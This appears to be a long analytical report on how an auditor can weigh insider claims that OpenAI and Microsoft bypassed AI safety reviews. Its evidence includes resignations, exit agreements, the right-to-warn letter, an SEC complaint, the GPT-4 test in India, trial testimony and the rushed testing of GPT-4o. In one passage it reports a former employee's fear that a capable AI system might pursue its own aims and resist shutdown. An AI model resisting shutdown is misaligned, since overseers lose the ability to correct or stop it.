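An auditor could learn more by checking each of Robinson's 12 launches. She would ask OpenAI for the test logs, the reports and the advisory group's recommendation, and compare their dates with the release date. She could also ask OpenAI to release Robinson from his confidentiality duties for a private interview about which launches had worried him. Gaps in the logs for two or three launches would show that his public silence meant little. Complete logs for all 12 would be evidence against any bypass in those launches that logs could reveal, though Robinson could still be right about the culture. The 12 would also leave out any launch that never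 got a safety report.

OpenAI's reply also does little to show whether safety reviews were bypassed. A spokesperson told reporters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, which partly answers the complaint about backups. Robinson hadn't alleged a skipped step, so OpenAI had no reason to deny one, and neither's silence on the point shows whether a step was skipped.

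### What an exit can reveal

A resignation shows that someone has lost confidence, and that person may have been in a position to know. Giving up a senior job is a sacrifice, so a public resignation is better evidence of sincerity than an anonymous complaint. Talking Points Memo reports that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the people predicting disaster, and that after three years there he could no longer dismiss the warnings. This change of mind makes him a more interesting witness, though the article also raises the possibility that he had simply absorbed his colleagues' assumptions. Either way, sincerity is poor evidence of whether a particular test was run, because a sincere person can be wrong about a log they have never seen.

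Several departures from one team may be stronger evidence than a single departure, but only if the people left for separate reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he estimated about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He said that people concerned with AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized", but conceded that he had no access to what was happening among the company's leaders. In 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, who led its work on AI ethics, left before Robinson resigned.

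Suppose five testers leave Larkfield in a month. The auditor has five leads if each tester found missing tests on a different project, but only one, a bad meeting with the chief executive, if that is why all five left. A reorganisation can also cause several people to leave at once. When OpenAI disbanded the AGI readiness team, other members may have left because their jobs had disappeared. The auditor should therefore ask the five separately why they left, preferably before they have read one another's posts.

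Several departures close together can be a cause of skipped review steps as well as a result. If Larkfield had ten testers in March and five in May, the auditor should ask who ran each of Heron 4's tests and whether they had done it before. The question matters even if all five left happily for better-paid jobs. This is probably the most practical use of news about departures, because nobody has to guess at motives.

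When the New Yorker asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, why so many safety researchers had left, he said that his "vibes" didn't fit much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This explanation involves no breach, and it is consistent with several of the resignations, which read as disagreements over the company's purpose. It is also convenient for Altman because it blames no one. A researcher who saw a manager cancel a required test might also say that she no longer fitted in, so a statement about poor fit doesn't rule out a bypassed review.

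### The people nobody hears from

News coverage favours people who leave angry. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led OpenAI's Preparedness work, the programme behind its safety framework, so he was probably closer to the reviews than most of the people in the table. He left that role without a protest and became an intern on one of the company's healthcare teams, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the framework's successor and would probably stay involved in preparedness in some way. He wrote that he missed hands-on work, and that may be the only reason he changed roles. A count of resignations would omit this change, although it put different people in charge of OpenAI's reviews.

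No developer publishes how many safety staff stayed, left content, or left unhappy and said nothing. Suppose 20 of Larkfield's 100 safety staff leave in a year and two of them write critical essays. Outsiders couldn't tell from the essays whether those two were the only ones with a complaint or whether ten others had seen worse, taken new jobs and kept quiet. Infobae reports that OpenAI lost at least 14 senior people in 2026, but they included heads of operations and product, so the figure is of little use for judging the safety teams.

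Staff who stay may share the concerns of those who resign. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the government to slow AI development through regulation. Most of the people with these concerns may therefore still work at the company. They could tell an auditor about current reviews, whereas a former employee's knowledge becomes outdated. Robinson considered staying to push for change but concluded that the company was moving too fast for that to work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

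People also leave for reasons they don't put in a farewell post. Leike joined Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, within weeks. A rival's new recruit may benefit when people think badly of his old employer, though someone who valued safety might also choose the company he thought safer. Robinson hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention and said the decision to speak out was entirely his own. Critics have accused some who resigned of joining a coordinated campaign to increase distrust of AI, but those accused deny it.

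A speaker's motives matter less when the claim is specific. If a former tester says that nobody ran the cyber tests on Heron 4 before 14 May, the job log will show whether she's right, even if she now works for a competitor and has a publicist. If she says that Larkfield's culture is broken, readers have no equivalent record to check and must rely much more on her judgement and honesty, so her new employer and publicist become relevant. Most of the statements in the table are of this second kind, for which readers most need to know the speaker's interests.

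### Forecasts of catastrophe

Many departing staff also predict disaster. Coxon accused both of his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, called the global race to build AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Robinson fears that a system with strong hacking abilities might pursue its own aims and resist shutdown, although he told NPR he thinks this is still some way off.

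Such a forecast can be right even if a developer runs every required test, since the tests may be too weak or the danger may come from another company, and it can be wrong even if the developer skips half of them. Someone's estimate of the chance of human extinction therefore shouldn't affect an auditor's opinion of whether Larkfield tested Heron 4, though it may affect how important she thinks the question is and so how many hours she spends on the logs.

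Forecasts of extinction are mostly untestable. A researcher who sees a 20% chance that AI kills everyone would still think a decade without catastrophe the most likely outcome, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to check her forecast. Milder predictions are easier to check. Robinson argues that a company that works by trial and error will inevitably have failures from time to time, and that these will do more harm as models improve. A few years of incident reports could support or undermine that prediction, provided that companies disclose incidents consistently.

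The objection doesn't apply to statements about what a company has already done. Records can show whether Superalignment received its 20% of computing power and whether anyone tested the automatic shutdown before it failed. When a departing researcher's post mixes such statements with predictions, an auditor can assess each claim separately. In "This technology could end civilisation, and we shipped Heron 4 without the cyber tests", she could check the claim about the tests by the end of the day, though she can't settle the one about civilisation.

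## The right-to-warn letter and complaints to regulators

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company, and warned that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Anger over these terms led to an open letter from AI staff and a complaint to a federal regulator. Neither the letter nor the public part of the complaint names a safety review that anyone skipped.

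### OpenAI's exit agreements

The terms became public on 17 May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that they lasted for life. The blogger Willison quotes a passage from the article saying that even admitting the agreement existed violated it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reproduces some of the clauses, which covered "derogatory" statements as well as libellous ones and made the signer liable for any resulting damages. A true statement can be derogatory, so if Larkfield used the same contract, a former tester who announced that nobody had run the cyber tests on Heron 4 might be in breach even if the job log showed that she was right.

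OpenAI's staff often received most of their pay as equity in the company that vested, or became theirs, over time. In a second article, Vox published leaked exit documents. One letter told departing staff to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. After one man refused to sign, the company instead warned him that he would be shut out of future share sales. OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock market, and former staff could sell them only when the company arranged a sale, so he could have kept his equity and never been paid for it.

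Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who later estimated how many safety staff OpenAI had lost, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald. AIWI puts it at about $2 million and 85% of his family's net worth. Someone prepared to lose that much is probably sincere. But he had worked on governance and forecasting, and he told colleagues he resigned because he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", which is a disagreement claim. He also wasn't completely free to speak afterwards because, by his own account, the confidentiality duties he had accepted when he joined still bound him.

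Sam Altman apologised the day after the first Vox article. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Within a week the company removed the non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and released former staff from them, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo may therefore have kept the money he had been ready to give up.

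How much Altman knew is still in dispute. He signed company documents in April 2023 that allowed OpenAI to cancel former employees' equity, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treated his signature as evidence that he knew. The signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he read every clause. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of a company practice, apparently this one.

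Nobody disputes that the clauses existed, because the sources gave Vox the contracts. Within days, the argument shifted from whether the terms were real to who had approved them. A leaked copy of the job log or the Capabilities Report for Heron 4 would be equally strong evidence, because anyone could compare it with the rules.

### What the agreements did to the evidence

When a company can use money to keep former employees quiet, outsiders learn less from their silence. Suppose 100 people leave Larkfield and 20 of them know about a skipped test. If 10 of those 20 say so publicly, 10 of the 90 who stay quiet know about it. Silence is then mildly reassuring, because the chance that a quiet leaver knows about a skipped test is 11%, compared with 20% for leavers in general. If Larkfield instead threatens their equity and only one of the 20 speaks, 19 of the 99 who stay quiet know about it.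 That is 19%, so silence is hardly reassuring.

Because the agreement was secret, outsiders didn't know to correct for it. They could easily have taken the silence of former OpenAI staff as a sign that there was little to criticise.

The LessWrong post estimates that over 500 people may have signed the agreements, and reports that only five had publicly confirmed their release. That estimate is based on an incomplete list of former employees, not a count of signed agreements, and several people on the list turned out never to have signed. AIWI later cited the post for the claim that the agreements "had already bound over 500" people, a stronger claim than the post makes. Some people on the list had moved to jobs testing or regulating AI, where a hidden duty not to criticise one developer would matter most. A commenter replied that such jobs already discourage people from criticising companies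 in public, so the agreement may have made little difference to what they said.

OpenAI's release emails didn't fully clarify what former employees could say. One former employee learned that the company had lifted the ban on criticism, but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and asked for permission before telling anyone. In other emails, OpenAI said only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. Someone who stayed quiet in June 2024 might have had nothing to say or still been unsure what the contract allowed.

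Money may not have been the main reason people stayed silent, though. A former employee who had signed the agreement wrote in the comments that financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the clause didn't cover factual criticism. They thought confidentiality agreements and informal penalties, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate on research, were bigger obstacles. Confidentiality agreements cover what someone saw at work, whether or not it makes the company look bad.

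If that is right, dropping the non-disparagement clause lets a former tester call Larkfield careless, but not disclose that the job log for Heron 4 has a gap. OpenAI's change of policy should then have led to more public disagreement but very few claims that reviews were skipped. The resignation statements since 2024 mostly fit that pattern.

### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI staff. Five former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two other former employees and four current ones signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio,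 Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation, and OpenAI had fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that April, reportedly for leaking. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses Aschenbrenner's account, in which the company told him he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about security. Whichever account is right, colleagues with safety concerns might have hesitated to put them in writing.

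The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models and the quality of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said that until governments can oversee the companies properly, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent this. In their view, ordinary whistleblower law doesn't solve the problem because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

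That argument applied to skipped reviews. In June 2024 safety frameworks were voluntary, and California had no law requiring developers to follow their own. A tester who reported that Larkfield had released Heron 4 without the cyber tests would have been reporting a broken promise, and might have struggled to find a law that protected her.

The letter doesn't claim that any company skipped a required safety step, and it names no model, test or date. The signatories wrote only that companies "may be failing to address these issues". The closest claim came from Kokotajlo, who said in the New York Times that he had been told Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India without a safety board's approval. Microsoft denied this.

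In response to the letter, which alleged no particular breach, OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and already had an anonymous hotline. *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), in the tech newsletter Platformer, described the letter's charges as thin and complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their fears to their companies' products and decisions. Others were suspicious because some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose critics accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios about AI.

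Platformer also pointed out that the signatories had signed agreements forbidding them to say more. That is a fair defence of the letter's lack of allegations, but it doesn't make the letter evidence of a bypass. People who had seen a skipped test but couldn't describe it might have written this letter, and so might people who had seen no such thing but thought staff should be free to report one. The lack of allegations doesn't count for much in OpenAI's favour either, because the signatories' purpose was to change the rules on speaking.

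### What became of the four requests

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Two years later, the companies and lawmakers had gone furthest on the first.

| Request | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no loss of vested equity for such criticism | Largely met at OpenAI, which dropped the clauses from its standard paperwork. Anthropic says it won't impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns. |
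| A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Partly met. OpenAI's anonymous line leads to its Compliance team, and California's SB 53 requires only an internal channel. |
| Support for open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets | Hard to judge from outside. Hundreds of OpenAI staff signed a public letter in July 2026 calling for slower AI development. |
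| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Not met at OpenAI, which allows staff to reveal secrets only where the law protects them. European law comes closest. |

In the fourth request, the signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use a company's anonymous process first if it has an adequate one. They claimed the freedom to go straight to the public only while no such process exists. The request matters most for skipped reviews, because proof that a test never ran, such as the job log for Heron 4, is nearly always confidential.

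AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing SB 53 and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, though it concedes that the direct link is unknown. Both measures address problems he helped make public, but lawmakers had other reasons to act, and AIWI itself campaigns on the issue.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more people complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with employees. On 1 July their lawyers sent a letter about the complaint to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post made the letter public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. The Post had obtained it from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, which had received it from legally protected whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements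 with employees*.

The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (KKC), which represented the complainants, kept the complaint itself confidential. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
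- Staff had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The consent requirement would have been the most damaging to a report about a safety review. The Heron 4 tester would have to ask Larkfield for permission before going to the SEC, and her request would warn the people she wanted to report.

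All four allegations concern the right to speak. The relevant SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation, so a contract's wording alone can violate it. The SEC could fine OpenAI under this rule without examining any test logs, so a fine would not be evidence that OpenAI had skipped a test.

According to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), the complaint sought an investigation into the agreements and into any misconduct that staff "may have been intimidated from disclosing". Kohn, the complainants' lawyer, didn't describe any such misconduct or say that it had occurred. The four remedies his firm listed all concerned the agreements and the secrecy around them. They included handing over the contracts for inspection, telling staff about their rights, and paying a fine for each improper agreement.

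OpenAI had begun to withdraw the terms by then, but this wouldn't necessarily protect it from a penalty. In 2015, in its first case of this kind, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact the employees who had signed.

Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper couldn't establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No penalty against OpenAI appears to have followed. The SEC was still enforcing the rule in May 2026, when it fined the retailer Foot Locker over its separation agreements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). In OpenAI's case, it may have decided that the company's changes were enough, or had other reasons that it never made public.

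Congress also took up the complaint. In a letter to Altman on 1 August 2024, Grassley (2024) cited it alongside a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model. He said he wanted to oversee the company's safety protocols and its agreements, but his three numbered questions covered only changes to the agreements, employees' requests to talk to federal authorities, and SEC investigations of the company. He didn't ask which tests OpenAI had run on GPT-4o, or when. Full answers would have helped show whether staff could report a skipped test, but not whether OpenAI had skipped any.

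His letter also isn't a second source for the rushed tests, because it repeats what the newspaper published. An auditor who finds the same allegation in a news story, a senator's letter and a watchdog's report should trace each version to its origin before counting it more than once.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, found that the company's AI image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He first reported this inside Microsoft, and in 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He also took his complaint to the Senate and the public.

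Microsoft never took the product off the market but updated some of its safety features, according to AIWI. AIWI's case table lists the safety updates as the outcome and mentions no action by the FTC. Jones was still working at Microsoft when AIWI last updated the table in March 2026. AIWI relied on public sources and didn't check its account with the company.

Jones's claim was much easier to test than most claims about a safety review, because anyone with access to Copilot Designer could type in a request and look at the picture. Microsoft could dispute how often the filter failed or how bad the results were, but it could hardly deny that the filter sometimes failed.

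Harmful pictures don't show that Microsoft bypassed a review, however. Its reviewers might have tested the filter, seen some failures and approved the release anyway. They might have run every required test and missed the requests that Jones tried. Or nobody might have tested the filter at all. To find out which happened, an investigator would need Microsoft's release rules, the test results and the date of approval, and Jones's pictures would be a good reason to ask for them. Conversely, the FTC could find nothing wrong with Heron 4 and never learn that nobody had run its cyber tests.

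A complaint about a product can still achieve a lot when a regulator has the power to act. Lukasz Krupski, who worked for the carmaker Tesla, reported safety problems, including some with its driver assistance system. AIWI says his reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. He also won two court cases against Tesla, but received only about £10,000 and was still out of work. In that case, too, the regulators could examine cars already on the road and did not have to rely on his word alone.

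### Complaints since 2025

AI staff can now take complaints to the California Attorney General under SB 53 and to the EU's AI Office under the AI Act. AIWI's overview of whistleblowing cases, which runs to early 2026, describes no filing to either. Staff may still have reported skipped reviews without the public hearing about it, because they can report confidentially and the Attorney General doesn't have to publish even a summary until 2027.

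AIWI did find a shift towards the press. Between March 2025 and February 2026 it identified 16 cases in which insiders had raised concerns about AI developers anonymously through journalists. Six concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI, which develops the Grok models. Most were about matters other than testing, such as child safety, military contracts and efforts to find leakers, but one was about shortened safety tests at OpenAI.

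This shift can make it harder to prove that a company skipped a test, because a regulator may have the power to demand the logs, whereas a reporter has to rely on what sources hand over. But a reporter can publish within days, while a report to a regulator may never lead to anything public. An employee who wants both can keep a dated copy of her complaint to the regulator, so that if the story comes out later, she can show what she reported and when.

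AIWI also found that all six of its named whistleblowers, including Jones and Krupski, had an effect on their companies. But AIWI counts increased public scrutiny as an effect, and it chose from cases that were already known, so it would be unlikely to include an employee whose complaint a regulator never acted on or made public. The six cases show that speaking up can change a company's behaviour, but not how often it does.

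### A case built from public documents

Outsiders can also accuse a developer of breaking its rules. In "The OpenAI Files", two nonprofit watchdogs collected legal documents, news coverage and insiders' accounts to question OpenAI's leadership and its commitment to safety (Nolan, 2025). The collection is useful for finding allegations, but much of it had appeared elsewhere, and an auditor would have to check the allegations against the original documents and witnesses.

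In February 2026, The Midas Project, one of the two watchdogs, made the more specific accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's published safety rules required a model at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

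OpenAI rejected the accusation, saying it was confident that it had complied with the law and that the model had gone through its full testing and governance process. In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined strong cyber abilities with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and according to its tests and internal experts, this one did not. It acknowledged that the rule's wording was ambiguous.

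This is a skip claim, and it is more precise than any in the right-to-warn letter, although the people who made it had never worked on the release. They could make it because the rules, the cyber rating and the safety report were all public. The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what the rule meant. To decide whether OpenAI broke the law, the Attorney General would also have to establish which of OpenAI's safety documents SB 53 required it to follow on the day of release.

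But the watchdog couldn't see how OpenAI had arrived at its reading of the rule. An employee could say whether the reviewers had always read it that way or had adopted that reading after seeing the model's cyber scores. The reviewers' dated messages would show whether she was right.

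## Press accounts and sworn testimony about particular reviews

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model on users in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed it. A former OpenAI employee described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied the claim, then admitted it was true after the story appeared. Few other public claims that a developer skipped a safety review have been confirmed as firmly. Insiders have also told reporters or a court about the reviews of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and later models, but most of them describe haste or ignored warnings rather than a skipped review.

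### The GPT-4 test in India

The former employee was Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the right-to-warn letter, whose account Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. He had heard that Microsoft didn't get the safety board's approval first. He also said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

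As a governance researcher, Kokotajlo had no evident role in Bing or on the safety board, so his account was second-hand.

Microsoft (2023) described the rule he had in mind in a document for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The two companies had agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review by their joint Deployment Safety Board before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021 and named GPT-4 among the models it had reviewed. A reader would have assumed that the board reviewed GPT-4 before any member of the public used it.

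In late November 2022, long before anyone publicly questioned the approval, some users in India complained on Microsoft's own support forum about a chatbot, according to Futurism's *Beta Busted*. The complaints attracted wider attention only after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in the West more than two months later. A Microsoft spokesperson then said that the company had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" for more than a year. Semafor reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had thoroughly assessed the chatbot's technology before releasing it. His statement could be true of the Western launch even though nobody had reviewed the test in India.

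The forum posts showed that a chatbot was misbehaving, but not which model it used or whether a board had approved it. The users may even have been complaining about a model older than GPT-4. Someone inside had to report that the approval was missing.

According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building its Bing chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4. If so, Microsoft went ahead against its partner's advice, but that doesn't mean it skipped a required review.

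### Microsoft's denial and reversal

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first told Roose that the India tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

Shaw issued a second statement after the story came out. He said Microsoft had done "more research" and discovered that Bing ran "a small flight", a trial of a new feature on a limited group of users, in which some results came from an early version of GPT-4. He added that the safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

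Microsoft's denial is still in circulation. The NZ Herald's copy of the story has only Shaw's first statement. Platformer, writing before the reversal, called the India test Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" and noted that Microsoft denied it. Anyone relying on either would think it was only Kokotajlo's word against Microsoft's.

In this case, a second-hand claim was right despite an official denial. Shaw may have made an honest mistake, since his reference to more research suggests that nobody had properly checked the test records the first time. If Larkfield denied within hours that it had skipped the cyber tests on Heron 4, an auditor should ask who had checked the job log before the company answered.

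Roose wrote that Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, but Shaw's statement covers only part of them. Shaw conceded that the test used an early version of GPT-4 and had no prior review, but not that the board knew of the problem and let Microsoft carry on.

Whether the test broke a rule depends on what the rule was in 2022. Microsoft could have argued that a small trial of an unfinished model wasn't a "first release". It's also unclear which body was in charge, because Shaw spoke of a predecessor to the safety board in early 2023, while Microsoft's document dates the joint board's processes to 2021. But Shaw didn't claim that the test was exempt, and the board's later approval suggests that the test was within its remit. That approval doesn't satisfy a rule that requires review in advance. The evidence supports Kokotajlo's claim that the review was skipped, and supports it well,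 though Microsoft's staff seem to have skipped it rather than OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

In March 2025, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published an account of the India test from sources much closer to OpenAI's board. She added that Altman never told the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. Hagey interviewed more than 250 people, named and anonymous, for her book on Sam Altman, according to *Anonymous Sources*, AIWI's collection of cases in which insiders mostly went to the press.

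According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the book, Altman also told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If this is right, Altman gave the directors false information. But a review was bypassed only if someone released the other two enhancements before the safety board had approved them, and the summary doesn't make clear whether that happened.

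The India test was one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Months before Kokotajlo spoke publicly, they evidently believed that the test had gone ahead without approval. But they said they dismissed Altman because he hadn't been consistently candid with them, so their decision shows more about their trust in him than about the safety board's procedures.

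One of them, Tasha McCauley, later explained this under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in 2026. In a recorded deposition, McCauley said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra. Directors with such doubts have a reason to ask for the safety board's decisions directly.

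### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

At the trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about a different model. She said Altman had told her that the company's legal department had decided the new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

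Harrison Dupré doesn't name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. AIWI's summary of Hagey's reporting describes a dispute over whether the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, which a lawyer denied. According to that summary, Altman made the statement to the board, but Murati testified that he made it to her, and he may have made it to both.

Murati had first-hand knowledge of part of the story. She took part in the conversation with Altman and then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to TechYes (2026). Kwon knew better than she did what the legal department had actually decided, so his own testimony or messages would be stronger evidence on that point.

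Murati's testimony doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released without review. Someone could have falsely claimed that the model was exempt, and Murati could have discovered that the claim was false and sent the model to the safety board. She described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Molo had asked him to assume the facts, and Schizer had no knowledge of them, so his answer is evidence about a board's duties, not about how the model was released.

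The dispute resembles the case of the Larkfield product manager who labels Heron 4 a minor update to keep it out of the review. If the legal department had the authority to exempt GPT-4 Turbo and did so, releasing it without a review was within the rules. If Altman invented the exemption and the model then skipped the review, that was a bypass, and also an override because he was the chief executive. Murati's evidence supports the claim that Altman invented the exemption, but the claim that the model skipped the review rests only on Molo's contention.

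Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and the other side's lawyers can question them. Murati has since co-founded her own AI company, but she doesn't seem out to destroy Altman. She complained that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", yet wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Former director Shivon Zilis, another witness, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Even if accurate, her evidence concerns what the directors heard, and she cited no rule that required OpenAI to ask them.

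The trial lawyers also chose what to ask, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, restricted them. She warned them that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. OpenAI's general reply was that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't show that the jurors disbelieved Murati, because Musk could lose his claim about the charitable mission regardless of what Altman had told her about the lawyers.

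For both models, the safety board's own dated decisions would settle more than any further testimony.

| Record | What it can establish | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2023 description of the safety board | The companies had a rule requiring review before first release | Published |
| Forum complaints from November 2022 | A Microsoft chatbot was misbehaving in India before the Western launch | Public from the start |
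| Shaw's second statement | The India test used an early GPT-4 and had no prior review | Quoted by Roose |
| Murati's deposition | What she says Altman told her about the lawyers | Played in court |
| Executives' screenshots of Altman's alleged lies | Possibly what he wrote about the lawyers' view | Described in Hagey's reporting, according to AIWI |
| The safety board's decisions, with dates | Whether and when it reviewed the India test, the three enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo | Not quoted by Roose or in the Piedmont Exedra's trial report |

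### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date in May. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They said some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process," according to the copy of the article in the Sun Journal.

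GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, in a version that predated the 2025 text Larkfield copied. The Post reported that the framework called for human evaluators, including biology specialists, and for outside auditors if the risks were high enough. None of the three sources named a required test that the team skipped or a minimum testing period that it cut short.

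OpenAI replied through a member of its preparedness team, also anonymous, who confirmed that the tests had taken one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said it was long enough to complete them. He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed before the final model arrived and had evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

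The team member concluded, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time in future.

Both sides therefore agree that the testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. Fortune (2024) later reported, citing unnamed sources, that staff had nine days. The figures are compatible if the tests took seven of those nine days, but Fortune may instead have gotten a different count from other people. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, complained in a podcast of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. His complaint is weak support for the account of GPT-4o's testing because he had left in February, before the testing.

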